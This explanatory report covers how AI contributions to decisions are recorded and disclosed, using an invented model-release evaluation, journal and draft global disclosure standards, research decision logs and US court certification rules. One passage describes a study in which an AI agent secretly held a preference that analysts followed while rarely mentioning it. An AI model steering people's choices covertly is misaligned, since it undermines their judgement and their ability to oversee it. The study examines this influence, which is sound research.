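In this invented case, a company wants to know whether its model, Heron, could help a beginner break into a business's computer network. Ruiz leads the evaluation, Okafor is a security expert, and Holt decides on releases. The team uses an AI assistant from another company. Before the test, they agree that Heron will need restrictions if it solves more than 4 of 40 tasks.

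| Step | Proposer | AI version | Inputs seen | Output | Human changes | Checks made | Reasons | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Ruiz | None | Incident reports | The question about beginners | None | Okafor compares it with recent attacks | Heron is good at coding | Holt |
| Design the test | Assistant (tasks), Ruiz (limit of 4) | Assistant 4.2 | The question, 20 older tasks | 50 tasks | Ruiz removes 10 | Okafor solves 8 tasks himself | Answers to those 10 were online | Okafor |
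| Run the test | Ruiz | Heron 0.9 (under test) | 40 tasks, settings file | 40 transcripts | Ruiz reruns 2 tasks | Ruiz confirms that all 40 finished | A network fault had stopped 2 | Ruiz |
| Score the answers | Assistant | Assistant 4.2 | Transcripts, marking scheme | 3 tasks solved | Okafor changes the total to 5 | Okafor marks 15 before seeing the AI's marks, then the other 25 | Heron used 2 valid methods missing from the scheme | Ruiz |
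| Interpret the scores | Ruiz and assistant, separately | Assistant 4.2 | Final scores and transcripts; neither sees the other's view | Ruiz: delay. Assistant: release to vetted security firms | Ruiz rejects the assistant's claim that beginners couldn't copy the attacks | Ruiz rereads the 5 solved transcripts | 2 of the attacks need little skill | Ruiz |
| Recommend | Assistant (vetted firms), Ruiz (retest in 90 days) | None for the text | Both views, final scores | Release to vetted firms, retest in 90 days | Ruiz writes all the text | Okafor argues for delay | Firms can use Heron to find flaws, and vetting excludes beginners | Ruiz |
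| Approve | Ruiz | None | Recommendation, both views and scores, but no transcripts | Approval | None | Holt questions Okafor about the 2 changed marks | Holt thinks vetting answers Okafor's objection | Holt |

Ruiz wrote every word of the recommendation, but its central idea came from the assistant, so a disclosure statement about the text alone could truthfully report no AI use. Okafor's two changes moved Heron from below the limit to above it, so a critic would probably examine those marks first. The record also shows two weaknesses in the process, which are that Okafor both approved the test and later corrected its scores, and that Holt relied on other people's reading of the transcripts.

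Existing software can record some of this automatically. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, writes a log for every evaluation task, according to the institute's *Log Files*. An earlier version of that documentation lists each test item's input, output, target answer and score among the log's contents. A code example on SkillsMP shows how someone correcting an Inspect score can add their name and reason, as Okafor would need to do here.

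### The same case as a PROV graph

In a diagram, each entity, activity and agent would be a shape, and each row of the table below would be an arrow from the left-hand item to the right-hand one. The table starts at the approval and omits the choice of risk and the design of the test for brevity.

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | wasGeneratedBy | Holt's review |
| Holt's review | wasAssociatedWith | Holt, as approver |
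| Holt | actedOnBehalfOf | The company |
| Holt's review | used | Recommendation, Ruiz's first view, assistant's analysis, final scores |
| Recommendation | wasAttributedTo | Ruiz |
| Recommendation | wasDerivedFrom | Assistant's analysis, final scores |
| Assistant's analysis | wasGeneratedBy | Assistant's interpretation |
| Assistant's interpretation | wasAssociatedWith | Assistant 4.2 |
| Assistant's interpretation | used | Prompt, final scores, transcripts |
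| Ruiz's first view | wasGeneratedBy | Ruiz's interpretation |
| Ruiz's interpretation | used | Final scores, transcripts |
| Final scores | wasDerivedFrom | Assistant's scores, Okafor's corrections |
| Assistant's scores | wasGeneratedBy | Marking by Assistant 4.2 |
| Marking by Assistant 4.2 | used | Transcripts, marking scheme |
| Transcripts | wasGeneratedBy | Test run of Heron 0.9 |

If a customer asks why only security firms can use Heron, someone at the company can follow the graph's arrows from the approval to the recommendation, and then to the assistant's analysis, where the idea first appeared. If Assistant 4.2 turns out to mark too strictly, the company can follow the arrows in the other direction to find every score it produced and every recommendation that relied on one.

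The arrow from the recommendation to the assistant's analysis exists only because Ruiz recorded where the idea came from. Software could have logged that she opened the analysis, but not that she adopted its proposal. PROV-AGENT would add the assistant's settings to the graph, and HAIDL would add what Ruiz was looking at when she consulted the assistant and what she did next.

### Recording during the work or afterwards

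Writing the record afterwards takes much less effort. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* presents a standard file for declaring AI use, which takes about five minutes to add to a project, according to the article. The article's own declaration lists the AI's share as "mostly human" and the method of estimating it as "self-reported". Such a declaration is probably enough for a blog post, but it is much too weak for a decision like Heron's, because people who have written up an AI's idea often believe a week later that it was theirs.

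Automatic recording during the work takes little computing time or storage. Taufer and colleagues found that their software added at most 25 milliseconds to each exchange. A typical record was 4.5 kilobytes, and 95% were under about 62 kilobytes. At that larger size, ten thousand exchanges would need about 0.6 gigabytes.

People's time is the larger burden, since software can't supply their reasons or record a conversation in the corridor. Spending ten minutes on notes at each of Heron's seven steps would take 70 minutes and interrupt people seven times. It makes sense to let software record versions, inputs, outputs and times, and to ask people only for what it can't capture.

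### Writing down the person's view first

For the most important judgements, before she sees the AI's output, the reviewer should write down her own answer, her main reason and how confident she is. The software timestamps this note and only then shows her the AI's answer. If she changes her mind, she adds a second note and leaves the first unchanged.

This fits PROV well. By W3C's definition, an entity can't have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. If Ruiz saved her first view at 10:05 and opened the assistant's analysis at 10:40, the record supports her claim that the analysis didn't influence that view. But the record can't rule out that she had consulted another chatbot on her phone.

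The AI should not see the person's view first either, because it might simply agree. The Heron team kept the two views apart, so the company can see that Ruiz moved from "delay" to "restricted release" after reading the assistant's analysis. She may have been right to change her mind, but a critic now knows to examine that change.

The practice takes time because someone has to do the work without help. If marking a transcript takes twenty minutes, Okafor's first fifteen took five hours. People may also cling to an opinion once they have written it down, and lose some of the benefit of a good AI suggestion. An institution could limit the practice to judgements that might change the outcome, such as the pass mark, a sample of the scores and the final recommendation. It would add little to the reruns after the network fault.

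### Keeping rejected options

A record that includes only the accepted option makes a decision look easier than it was. If a vetted firm later misused Heron, the company would need to know whether anyone had foreseen this and why Holt had disagreed with Okafor's argument for delay. PROV can include a rejected option as something the review used without treating the decision as derived from it.

An AI can produce fifty options in a minute, and keeping them all in the decision record would make the few that mattered hard to find. A workable rule is to keep any option that someone argued for, with a sentence on why it was rejected. The interaction log can hold the rest. Even a short list carries legal risk, since an opponent in court could quote a warning that the decision-makers rejected.

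### How much detail to record

HL7 has already had to limit how much detail its FHIR guide calls for. An earlier version described four levels, from a simple label to a full account of the people and AI systems involved. It called the fullest level very verbose and suggested that it might not be worth recording after a model's initial period of use. That version also let systems choose between the label and a provenance entry, so software that found no label still had to search for an entry. HL7 now requires the label in every case.

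For a release decision, each entry should record a choice that could have changed the result. Okafor's two corrections each need an entry, but the assistant's spelling corrections don't. Nobody can trace an error if the record has too little detail, but too much detail means staff will spend hours on entries that nobody reads. A short decision record with links to full logs stored separately avoids most of this problem, although someone has to maintain the links.

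### How long to keep it

Spinellis argues for recording provenance partly because people may discover a problem in code long after it was written. The same is true of a safety evaluation, so a company should keep the decision record for at least as long as anyone uses the model or relies on the evaluation, and for as long afterwards as someone could bring a claim.

Keeping the full logs for so long is harder to justify. They contain more private material, and a thief could take them or a court could order the company to produce them. But if the company deletes them early, the links in the decision record stop working, and an investigator could read that Okafor changed two marks but be unable to check whether he was right. One compromise is to keep the transcripts and prompts behind the important choices for as long as the decision record, and delete routine logs earlier. The drawback is that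 someone must decide what is important before anybody knows what will go wrong. Old logs also become less useful once nobody can run the AI version that produced them.

### Protecting confidential material

Heron's transcripts contain working attacks, and publishing the tasks would let future models train on the answers. The record can refer to such files by an identifier and keep the files in a restricted store. In W3C's own example, the provenance of a public document refers to archived emails that only members can open. In health care, HL7 advises protecting prompts because they may contain patient data.

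PROV's bundles let a company keep a complete internal record and publish a shorter one, each with a named author. The public version for Heron could show that the assistant proposed the restriction and that Okafor objected, without describing any attack. Outside readers would have to trust the company about the hidden files unless an independent auditor could open them. A hash in the public record would at least let the auditor check that a file had not changed since the company recorded it. Restricting access also slows the company's own work, because an engineer tracing an error may have to wait for permission to read the transcript that explains it.

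## What do scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to report?

Scientific journals usually ask for a few sentences about AI use, whereas the Heron record has an entry for every step, including the options the team turned down. Journals broadly agree that AI cannot be an author and that researchers should report some uses of it, but they differ over which ones.

### Who can be an author, and what must authors disclose?

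In recommendations from 2023 and 2024, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) ruled out AI authors. It asked researchers to acknowledge AI writing help in the acknowledgements and to describe in the methods section any AI used for data or figures. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors in all fields, also ruled out AI authors in 2023 and asked for disclosure in the methods. *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet* require disclosure, according to AI Usage Cards' *Why AI Transparency Matters*, and the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML have introduced requirements. In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors to describe a language model only if it was an important, original or non-standard part of the core method, and exempted writing and editing.

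The usual reason for keeping AI off the author list is that an author has to answer for the paper. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that these AI agents don't qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. *Putting the pencil down*, by an editor of a veterinary journal, puts it more practically, saying that every author must be able to defend the paper in public.

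Google DeepMind's mathematicians did not list AI as an author even where it had done enough to earn a person co-authorship. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper whose mathematical content came entirely from AI but whose only listed author is Tony Feng. The author list of such a paper doesn't show who did the thinking, so readers have to check the disclosure.

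That disclosure is often brief. In *An enteric-coated, co-spray-dried entecavir formulation maintains systemic exposure under fed conditions*, Kim, Park and colleagues declare that they used ChatGPT to improve the language, reviewed the result and take full responsibility. A separate statement uses CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles, to show which author conceived the study, developed the methods or wrote the draft. The statement lists only people, so it would not show whether a model had suggested a method.

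Some authors volunteer much more. *Single-cell and spatial omics in urologic cancer immunotherapy*, a review of published research, reports that AI helped draft search strategies, rules for which papers to retrieve first, and reasons for classifying them. The authors ran the searches, approved the final decisions and kept their original records separate from later revisions. They did not count the AI's output as independent human screening, which matters because reviews of this kind often rely on two people judging each paper independently.

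Journals' policies are still changing. The *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, two medical journals, now require an AI statement in every paper they publish. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) asks authors to name the AI tools they used and the tasks they used them for, and says there should be no penalty for using AI. *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026), from JMIR Publications, advises authors to name AI tools in the methods section, as they would any other research instrument. The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* does not require disclosures, although AI used to conduct the research still belongs in the methods, according to *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (Turner, 2026).

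All these rules depend on honest answers. *Putting the pencil down*, written by an editor, concedes that journals can ask authors whether they used AI but cannot check their answers.

### What would the draft global standard require?

Pennock sees an emerging consensus that researchers should disclose AI use, and continuing disagreement about which contributions count. A team working with the World Conferences on Research Integrity is trying to settle this with one standard for all fields. Its supporters include COPE, the International Science Council and STM, a publishers' association. In July 2026 the team published its second consultation draft, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers only research articles, not peer review reports, grant proposals, datasets or code.

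Under the proposed threshold, authors should disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To apply it, they ask whether a reader or reviewer in their field would reasonably need to know about the AI to understand how they did the research or judge its reliability. If AI made a choice that an expert would normally make, the authors should disclose it even if one of them later checked and confirmed it. Several minor uses can also add up to a substantive one.

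Spelling, grammar, polishing and formatting are generally exempt, although the team acknowledges that philosophers may regard language editing as substantive. The team also considered a numerical threshold, but found no clear way to calculate what proportion of a study's results AI had influenced. Attempts to assign percentages of the reasoning to people and AI fail for the same reason.

A threshold based on judgement is the better choice, but it requires authors to notice when AI has shaped their judgement. An author who misremembers a chatbot's idea as her own, as participants in the memory experiment often did, could apply the threshold conscientiously and still not disclose the chatbot's contribution.

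For uses that pass the threshold, the draft proposes 18 categories:

| Stage of the research | Proposed categories |
|---|---|
| Ideas and literature | Idea generation; hypothesis development; literature search; literature summary |
| Design | Study design; data collection method; data analysis plan |
| Data and code | Data collection; data creation; computer code; data cleaning |
| Analysis and figures | Quantitative analysis; qualitative analysis; data visualisation; figures or images |
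| Writing | Drafting; translation; editing or rewriting |

The list has no category for interpreting results, although the explanation of the threshold mentions interpretation. If an AI explained what a surprising result meant, the authors would have to report this under analysis or drafting, where a reader might not recognise it. The categories are also broad. "Data analysis plan" would cover both correcting a formula in the plan and choosing the whole analysis.

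The team has not decided where in the article this information should go. Authors could describe their use of AI in the methods, results and figure captions, which gives readers the context but makes them search for the details. A separate statement is easier to find and lets software compare articles. Its critics fear that authors would fill it in without much thought, and that it would treat AI differently from other research tools.

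Another open question is what authors should write if they have nothing to disclose. If an article doesn't mention AI, the authors may have used none, used it only in minor ways, hidden a substantive use or never considered the matter. Many people who answered the first consultation wanted a statement in every article, as many journals already require for conflicts of interest. The suggested wording is "The authors did not use any AI that meets the threshold for disclosure."

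This declaration is weaker than one stating that the authors used no AI. A researcher could still sign it if a model had corrected her grammar, or if she wrongly thought a model's suggestion was trivial. But it would at least force authors to consider the question, and anyone who knowingly hid a substantive use would be making a false statement. The draft lists several drawbacks, including extra work for authors and publishers, the risk of stigma, and the chance that the rule will look obsolete once AI use is routine.

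The dispute over verification is harder to resolve. At a conference session in May 2026, participants ranked the verification of AI outputs as the greatest risk. The draft offers several sample statements. In the shortest, the authors say that they reviewed and edited all AI-generated content. In a stricter version, they say that at least two authors reviewed it and checked it against primary sources. In the most specific samples, they say who did what. For example, Author A reruns every analysis with established scripts and compares the results with the raw data, and Author B checks the AI's interpretations against earlier studies.

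Supporters argue that such descriptions show how people stayed accountable. Opponents consider the work disproportionate. The short statement takes almost no effort to write but gives a sceptical reader nothing to follow up, while the specific version would let that reader ask Author A for the scripts. Requiring the specific version only for AI output that supports a main conclusion would avoid much of the burden. The consultation also asked whether authors should report what they could not check and whether they had kept their logs.

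The second consultation closed in October 2026. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues wrote in a guest post on the publishing blog *The Scholarly Kitchen* that they planned a third round for late 2026 to early 2027 to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard". For now, the threshold and categories are proposals, and authors have to follow each journal's own rules.

### One study, described twice

A disclosure under the draft standard would show which tasks AI influenced, but not necessarily which choices. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work so that other people can check those choices. He points out that AI systems now help researchers decide what to study. *Disclosure is not documentation* also argues that a disclosure statement can satisfy a journal's policy without showing readers how the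 authors worked.

In this invented example, Lind and Adeyemi test whether text-message reminders reduce missed clinic appointments. They randomly assign 2,400 patients to two equal groups, one of which gets reminders. Their article includes this disclosure statement:

> The authors used an AI assistant to edit the text and to write and debug the analysis code. They made all scientific decisions, checked the results and take full responsibility for the article.

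Real statements can look much like this. In *Beyond leaf mass per area*, a study of oak leaves, the authors disclose help with both language and code, and say that they made all the scientific decisions themselves. Lind and Adeyemi's decision record would add the following:

| Date | Proposal | Proposer | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Send reminders two days ahead | Lind | Adeyemi accepts | Patients can still rearrange their day |
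| 9 March | Leave out patients who need an interpreter | Assistant | Lind rejects | They miss more appointments than most |
| 14 May, two days after the team first saw the results | Count same-day cancellations as missed | Assistant | Adeyemi accepts | The clinic can't refill the slot |
| 20 May | Report the original definition too | Lind | Adeyemi accepts, but only in an appendix | The abstract has no room |
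| 21 May | Say that reminders work by preventing forgetfulness | Assistant | Lind changes "work" to "may work" | Nobody asked patients why they missed appointments |

The third entry changes the study's conclusion. Under the original definition, 240 of the 1,200 patients without reminders missed their appointment (20%), compared with 204 of the 1,200 with reminders (17%). The difference is 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 6.1), so the data are compatible with no effect. Counting same-day cancellations raises the rates to 26% and 22%. The difference is then 4 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.4), and the researchers can report that reminders work.

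The disclosure statement is arguably true, since Adeyemi did decide to accept the new definition, and that definition may be the better one. But a reviewer who knew that an AI suggested it after the team had seen the results would ask for both analyses in the main text. Under the draft global standard, Lind and Adeyemi would have to disclose that AI shaped their data analysis plan, but they could do so without mentioning the definition or the date.

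Researchers also need to write the entries as they make each decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin secretly gave an AI agent a random preference on each analytical decision. Analysts followed that preference 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they later justified their choices.

A record this short also answers a common objection to keeping records. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* argues that logging every interaction is neither practical nor necessary. It asks researchers to state which models they used and for what, how they verified the outputs, and what human judgement they applied. Lind and Adeyemi's five entries record that judgement more precisely than a general description would.

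### Publishing the exchange with the AI

Some mathematicians want much fuller reporting because AI has changed how they work. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, objects that a sentence crediting a model with three lemmas doesn't describe a method. She notes that mathematicians didn't need a methods section when they all worked in much the same way, but she now wants one that could fill a page.

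Feng and colleagues propose a "human–AI interaction card", a summary in the paper that lists the main exchanges in order. One of their cards covers a paper on independent sets, groups of points in a network with no direct links between them. The two human authors ask for a proof of an inequality, and Gemini 3 Deep Think supplies it. When they ask about a harder version, Aletheia, DeepMind's mathematical research agent, gives them an outline with the crucial ideas, and they work out the details and find simpler proofs. People usually expect the reverse, with a person making the plan and AI filling in the steps.

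Researchers prepare the card for their own paper. DeepMind's cards link to the raw prompts and outputs, so a reader can check what the AI supplied, but not what the mathematicians said to each other or whether they left an exchange out. The linked files can also help readers resolve honest mistakes. The main text of the DeepMind paper attributes the first proof to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but the card names Gemini 3, and a reader would need the original files to find out which is right. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some collaborations are too messy for this format, and suggest that those researchers publish at least the prompts and outputs containing the AI's essential new insights.

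They also grade each result on two scales. The first measures autonomy: H for primarily human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work by AI. The second measures mathematical significance, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. The independent sets paper is C2, and Tony Feng's paper is A2. Grading significance separately makes it harder to present an easy problem that AI solved alone as a breakthrough. Mathematicians can have a reason to overstate the AI's part in their work, because doing so brings them publicity.

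The autonomy scale handles indirect influence badly. If a conversation with AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own, the result is graded H. Feng and colleagues accept that in such a case the research might never have happened without the AI. A reader who saw only the grade would think the AI hardly mattered.

### Recording who changed the direction of the work

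*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a dialog report that focuses on the points where a project changed course. An AI agent follows written instructions to compile the report from the transcript of a finished collaboration. The agent numbers the substantive turns and quotes the person word for word. It then counts the turns that changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for accepting a result, and separates the person's corrections of the AI from the AI's corrections of the person.

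For each turning point, the report gives the decisive quotation, what each party contributed and what the AI could have done better. It gives no overall "AI share" because its designers see no common unit for measuring an important correction, thousands of lines of code and a final approval. The person confirms the borderline cases, and the report gives both possible counts for them.

Eigner and colleagues give an example of a human choice that a dialog report should include. An AI checks the claim that the largest value of a certain function is 0.37. The maximum is about 0.3679, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is a rounded value. The software tests both the exact and rounded readings, and the author has to say which one was meant. Eigner and colleagues did not produce a dialog report for this example, so the report's usefulness here is untested.

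Without the transcript, a reader can't check the quotations or the number of corrections, and has to rely on a summary whose tone the researcher chose in advance, from direct to diplomatic. Neither the transcript nor the summary would include ideas that came up outside the chat.

### Logging decisions as they happen

UC OSPO Network's *TRACE* describes software that records decisions during research. Oliver Muellerklein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed it because he found it hard to document AI's role in his own research. He reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models and found that authors routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which suggestions they had accepted, revised or rejected.

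TRACE runs alongside whatever AI tool a researcher uses. For each decision, it records whether a person or the AI proposed it, whether anyone had asked for the proposal, and whether the researcher accepted, revised or rejected it. Someone with access to the record can follow these choices in order, which they couldn't do with an ordinary history of file changes.

In five projects at Berkeley, people and AI proposed decisions at roughly equal rates. For 74% of contributions, a person directed the work and AI carried it out. People corrected or overrode the AI in just over 12% of cases. Muellerklein treats the record as a measure of the AI's reliability, but a low rate of correction could also mean that people weren't checking carefully.

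*TRACE* (2026), a different project with the same name, focuses more on acceptance. Its system links each change in a project's files to a record of the working session, which contains the researcher's instructions, the agent's actions and choices, and the checks the agent ran. The researcher is always listed as the author of the change, and a separate line names the model if an agent did the work.

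The system records work as accepted only when someone enters a command that names the person accepting it, or names a delegate and the researcher who authorised it. Each piece of work has one of seven labels, including "not reviewed", "reviewed by a model" and "refused", so readers can distinguish work that a person or authorised delegate accepted from work that only a model reviewed.

### A full log of an X-ray experiment

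*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed record, which comes from a laboratory. One scientist and a team of AI agents studied films of tiny crystals at a powerful X-ray source in New York. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The system kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents, over three experiments and more than 50 hours.

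Another AI then reconstructed the decisions from these messages. It first labelled each message as an idea, decision, finding, correction or something else, without seeing who had sent it. Next, it extracted the individual contributions and linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it. Two of three AI verifiers had to agree before a link counted. Finally, it connected decisions to the changes in the code and to the results that followed.

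The scientist made 31 to 38% of the decisions, and the lead agent made 53 to 58%. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, so a word count would have greatly understated the scientist's role. When someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, the scientist made the decision in just over half of cases. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's ideas or evidence.

The log also shows how people and agents catch different errors. In the third experiment, the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, an error that could not be seen in the settings file. A specialist agent found and fixed the fault in the code.

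These percentages depend on AI judgements, so the researchers checked them against other raters. Two OpenAI models confirmed 79 to 94% of the chains of decisions and corrections they examined, and a human annotator confirmed 62 to 86%. People also found the basic labels difficult. Two annotators who sorted the same 60 messages had an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers kept only the chains that both OpenAI models accepted, the share of decisions in the sample that drew on someone else fell from 42–52% to 37–46%, so the general finding held. However, all three experiments involved the same scientist and instrument, and other teams may divide the work differently.

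Readers can download the definitions, the audit prompts and an edited excerpt of the results. The laboratory shares the full audit data only on request, subject to its security policy. Outsiders can therefore apply the same audit to another team's transcripts, but they can't recalculate the published percentages without the laboratory's permission.

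## How do courts and legal offices record AI use?

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its legal and factual claims have proper support. But language models sometimes invent cases, so many judges want more than a signature. Some require lawyers to report whether they used AI, much as journals do, while others ask only for an assurance that a person has checked the AI's output. Courts can enforce such rules more easily than journals can, because a judge can throw out a filing, fine the signer or refer a false statement for prosecution.

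### What lawyers have to certify

Many of these rules come from individual judges. In April 2026 a plaintiff in Texas admitted that he had relied on AI for his part of a joint report, which contained inaccuracies. The magistrate judge's order in *Laud Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026), on FindLaw, requires anyone who prepares a filing with AI to include a certificate that names each tool, explains how they used it and confirms the accuracy of every part it helped to prepare. The judge will assume that a filing without a certificate involved no AI.

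A judge in Orlando went further the next month. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains two certificates, one for filings prepared with AI and one for filings prepared without it. The signer must copy the one that applies word for word, under penalty of perjury. Anyone who used AI must describe how and certify that they personally read every case. Ordinary searches on Google or the legal database Westlaw don't count as AI, but when in doubt about anything else, the signer should disclose it. Each certificate has more than 200 words, nearly all about the signer's duties and liability, and a few words would fill the blank for describing what the AI did.

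A federal court in Colorado also requires a certificate whether or not the filer used AI. A plaintiff argued that this violated his right to free speech, among other things, but Judge Nina Wang rejected the challenge in April 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026). The Northern District of Texas requires the disclosure on the first page of the brief, and the judge can also order the lawyer to identify the parts that AI prepared, according to Yeary's (2026) survey of such orders. The Western District of North Carolina prohibits AI in filings.

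Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín in California has a standing order, which she quotes in *Oneto v. Watson* (2025), requiring lawyers to keep every prompt they give an AI tool in case it becomes relevant. The quoted passage doesn't mention the tool's answers. Whether an opponent can demand such material is a separate dispute.

### Courts that rely on the signature

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring lawyers to certify whether they had used generative AI in their filings, but decided against it. Under the draft rule, lawyers would have declared either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document or that a person had checked and approved all the AI-generated text. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the certificate largely redundant and warned of side disputes over the certificate itself. In its *Court Decision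 on Proposed Rule*, the Fifth Circuit reminded lawyers that existing rules require them to check their filings, and that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct.

New York's state courts reached a similar position with a rule called Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026 under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Lawyers may use AI without disclosing it, but they must review each paper carefully and, by signing it, certify that they have done so and that it contains no fabricated material. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports that the courts' advisory committee had considered this a better defence against invented citations than a disclosure requirement. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* notes that court users in Singapore don't have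 to disclose AI use either, but must check the AI's output.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest professional body for US lawyers, also starts from lawyers' existing duties. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is advisory. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* outlines the six areas it covers: competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, supervision and fees. How thoroughly a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers must tell a client about AI use if the client asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. The opinion creates no general duty to tell the court, but lawyers must still follow any local rule that does.

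### Certifying the tool or the result

Suppose a lawyer, Mercer, asks a model how to challenge a contract, and it suggests an argument she hadn't thought of. She writes the brief herself and reads every case she cites. The table shows what she would have to file under five rules. One of them, an order from the Florida court's Jacksonville division titled *In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, lets a lawyer certify either that nobody used generative AI in drafting and preparing the filing, or that a person has reviewed any language the AI drafted, including any that someone later edited.

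| Rule | What Mercer files | Would a reader learn where the argument came from? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas magistrate judge | A certificate naming the tool and its use | Yes, if she explains its use fully |
| Orlando | A certificate under penalty of perjury, describing the AI's part | Yes, if she describes it fully |
| Jacksonville | Unclear, because AI helped her prepare but drafted no language | Probably not |
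| Fifth Circuit's rejected draft | A statement that no AI helped draft the document | No |
| New York | Her signature | No |

The Fifth Circuit's draft would have missed the model's indirect influence on Mercer's brief because it covered only the writing of the text.

For invented citations, New York's approach seems better. A false citation does the same damage whether it came from a chatbot or a lawyer, and a judge can look up the case without knowing its source. A certificate disclosing AI use might also encourage judges to check that lawyer's brief more closely than the brief of someone who hid their AI use.

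But a signature under Part 161 doesn't show where the reasoning came from. US courts depend on each side to look for weaknesses in the other's case. If both lawyers and the judge's clerk ask the same model which arguments matter, all three may overlook the same one. The judge can't discover this by checking the citations, because they might all be correct. The Texas and Orlando certificates would show that both sides had used the same tool, but neither covers the clerk.

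### Two rulings withdrawn in 2025

On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to Senator Chuck Grassley in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and referred to sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in it. Three weeks earlier, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix that contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier cases. Lawyers in each case pointed out errors, and both judges removed their rulings from public view.

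After Grassley wrote to them, the judges explained in October what had happened. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant to summarise public documents from the case. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. His chambers prohibited this but had told staff about the policy only by word of mouth. In nearly identical words, both judges described their rulings as early drafts that had skipped the usual review and should never have reached the docket, the court's official list of filings, but neither explained in his letter who had put them there.

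Wingate said the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight". This is his own account, but it is plausible, since anyone checking the citations would probably have caught the errors, whatever their source. A decision record might have helped, because whoever was about to file the draft would have seen that no review had been recorded. It would have been less useful for revealing the intern's hidden AI use, which it would probably have missed if it relied on the intern to report it.

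Judge Neals now has a written policy and has strengthened his review of drafts. In Judge Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now independently reviews every draft before the judge sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft. The printouts make each citation easy to check, whether a person or an AI found it.

Neals's letter also shows why AI use is hard to define. He distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using research tools whose built-in AI features can't be avoided. The citation-checking software both judges use also contains AI. A certificate that no AI at all was involved would therefore be false for almost any modern ruling.

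Grassley had asked both judges to put the original rulings back on the docket so that the public could see what had happened. Wingate declined because he didn't want anyone to cite the flawed order, although the clerk's office has kept a copy and another is attached to a motion in the case. Neals's final opinion has a footnote about the withdrawn draft, but the footnote doesn't mention ChatGPT. Leaving the originals on the docket with a prominent "withdrawn" label would have addressed Wingate's concern and let readers compare the versions.

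### Telling the judge, the parties or nobody

On 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order, the federal courts received interim guidance on AI from their administrators. As the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes it, the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. It also recommends that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom, so a judge could follow this recommendation without disclosing anything.

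Practice varies widely. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and most of the 112 who replied had used AI at least occasionally. Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that roughly a third allowed it in their chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy. Because only 22% replied, these shares may not hold for federal judges as a whole.

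California judge Allison Goddard's *Chambers Guidelines for Use of Generative AI* (2025) let her clerks use only tools that she has approved. When they hand in work, they must tell her if they used one and be ready to explain how. This helps Goddard know which drafts to question, but it doesn't inform the people in the case.

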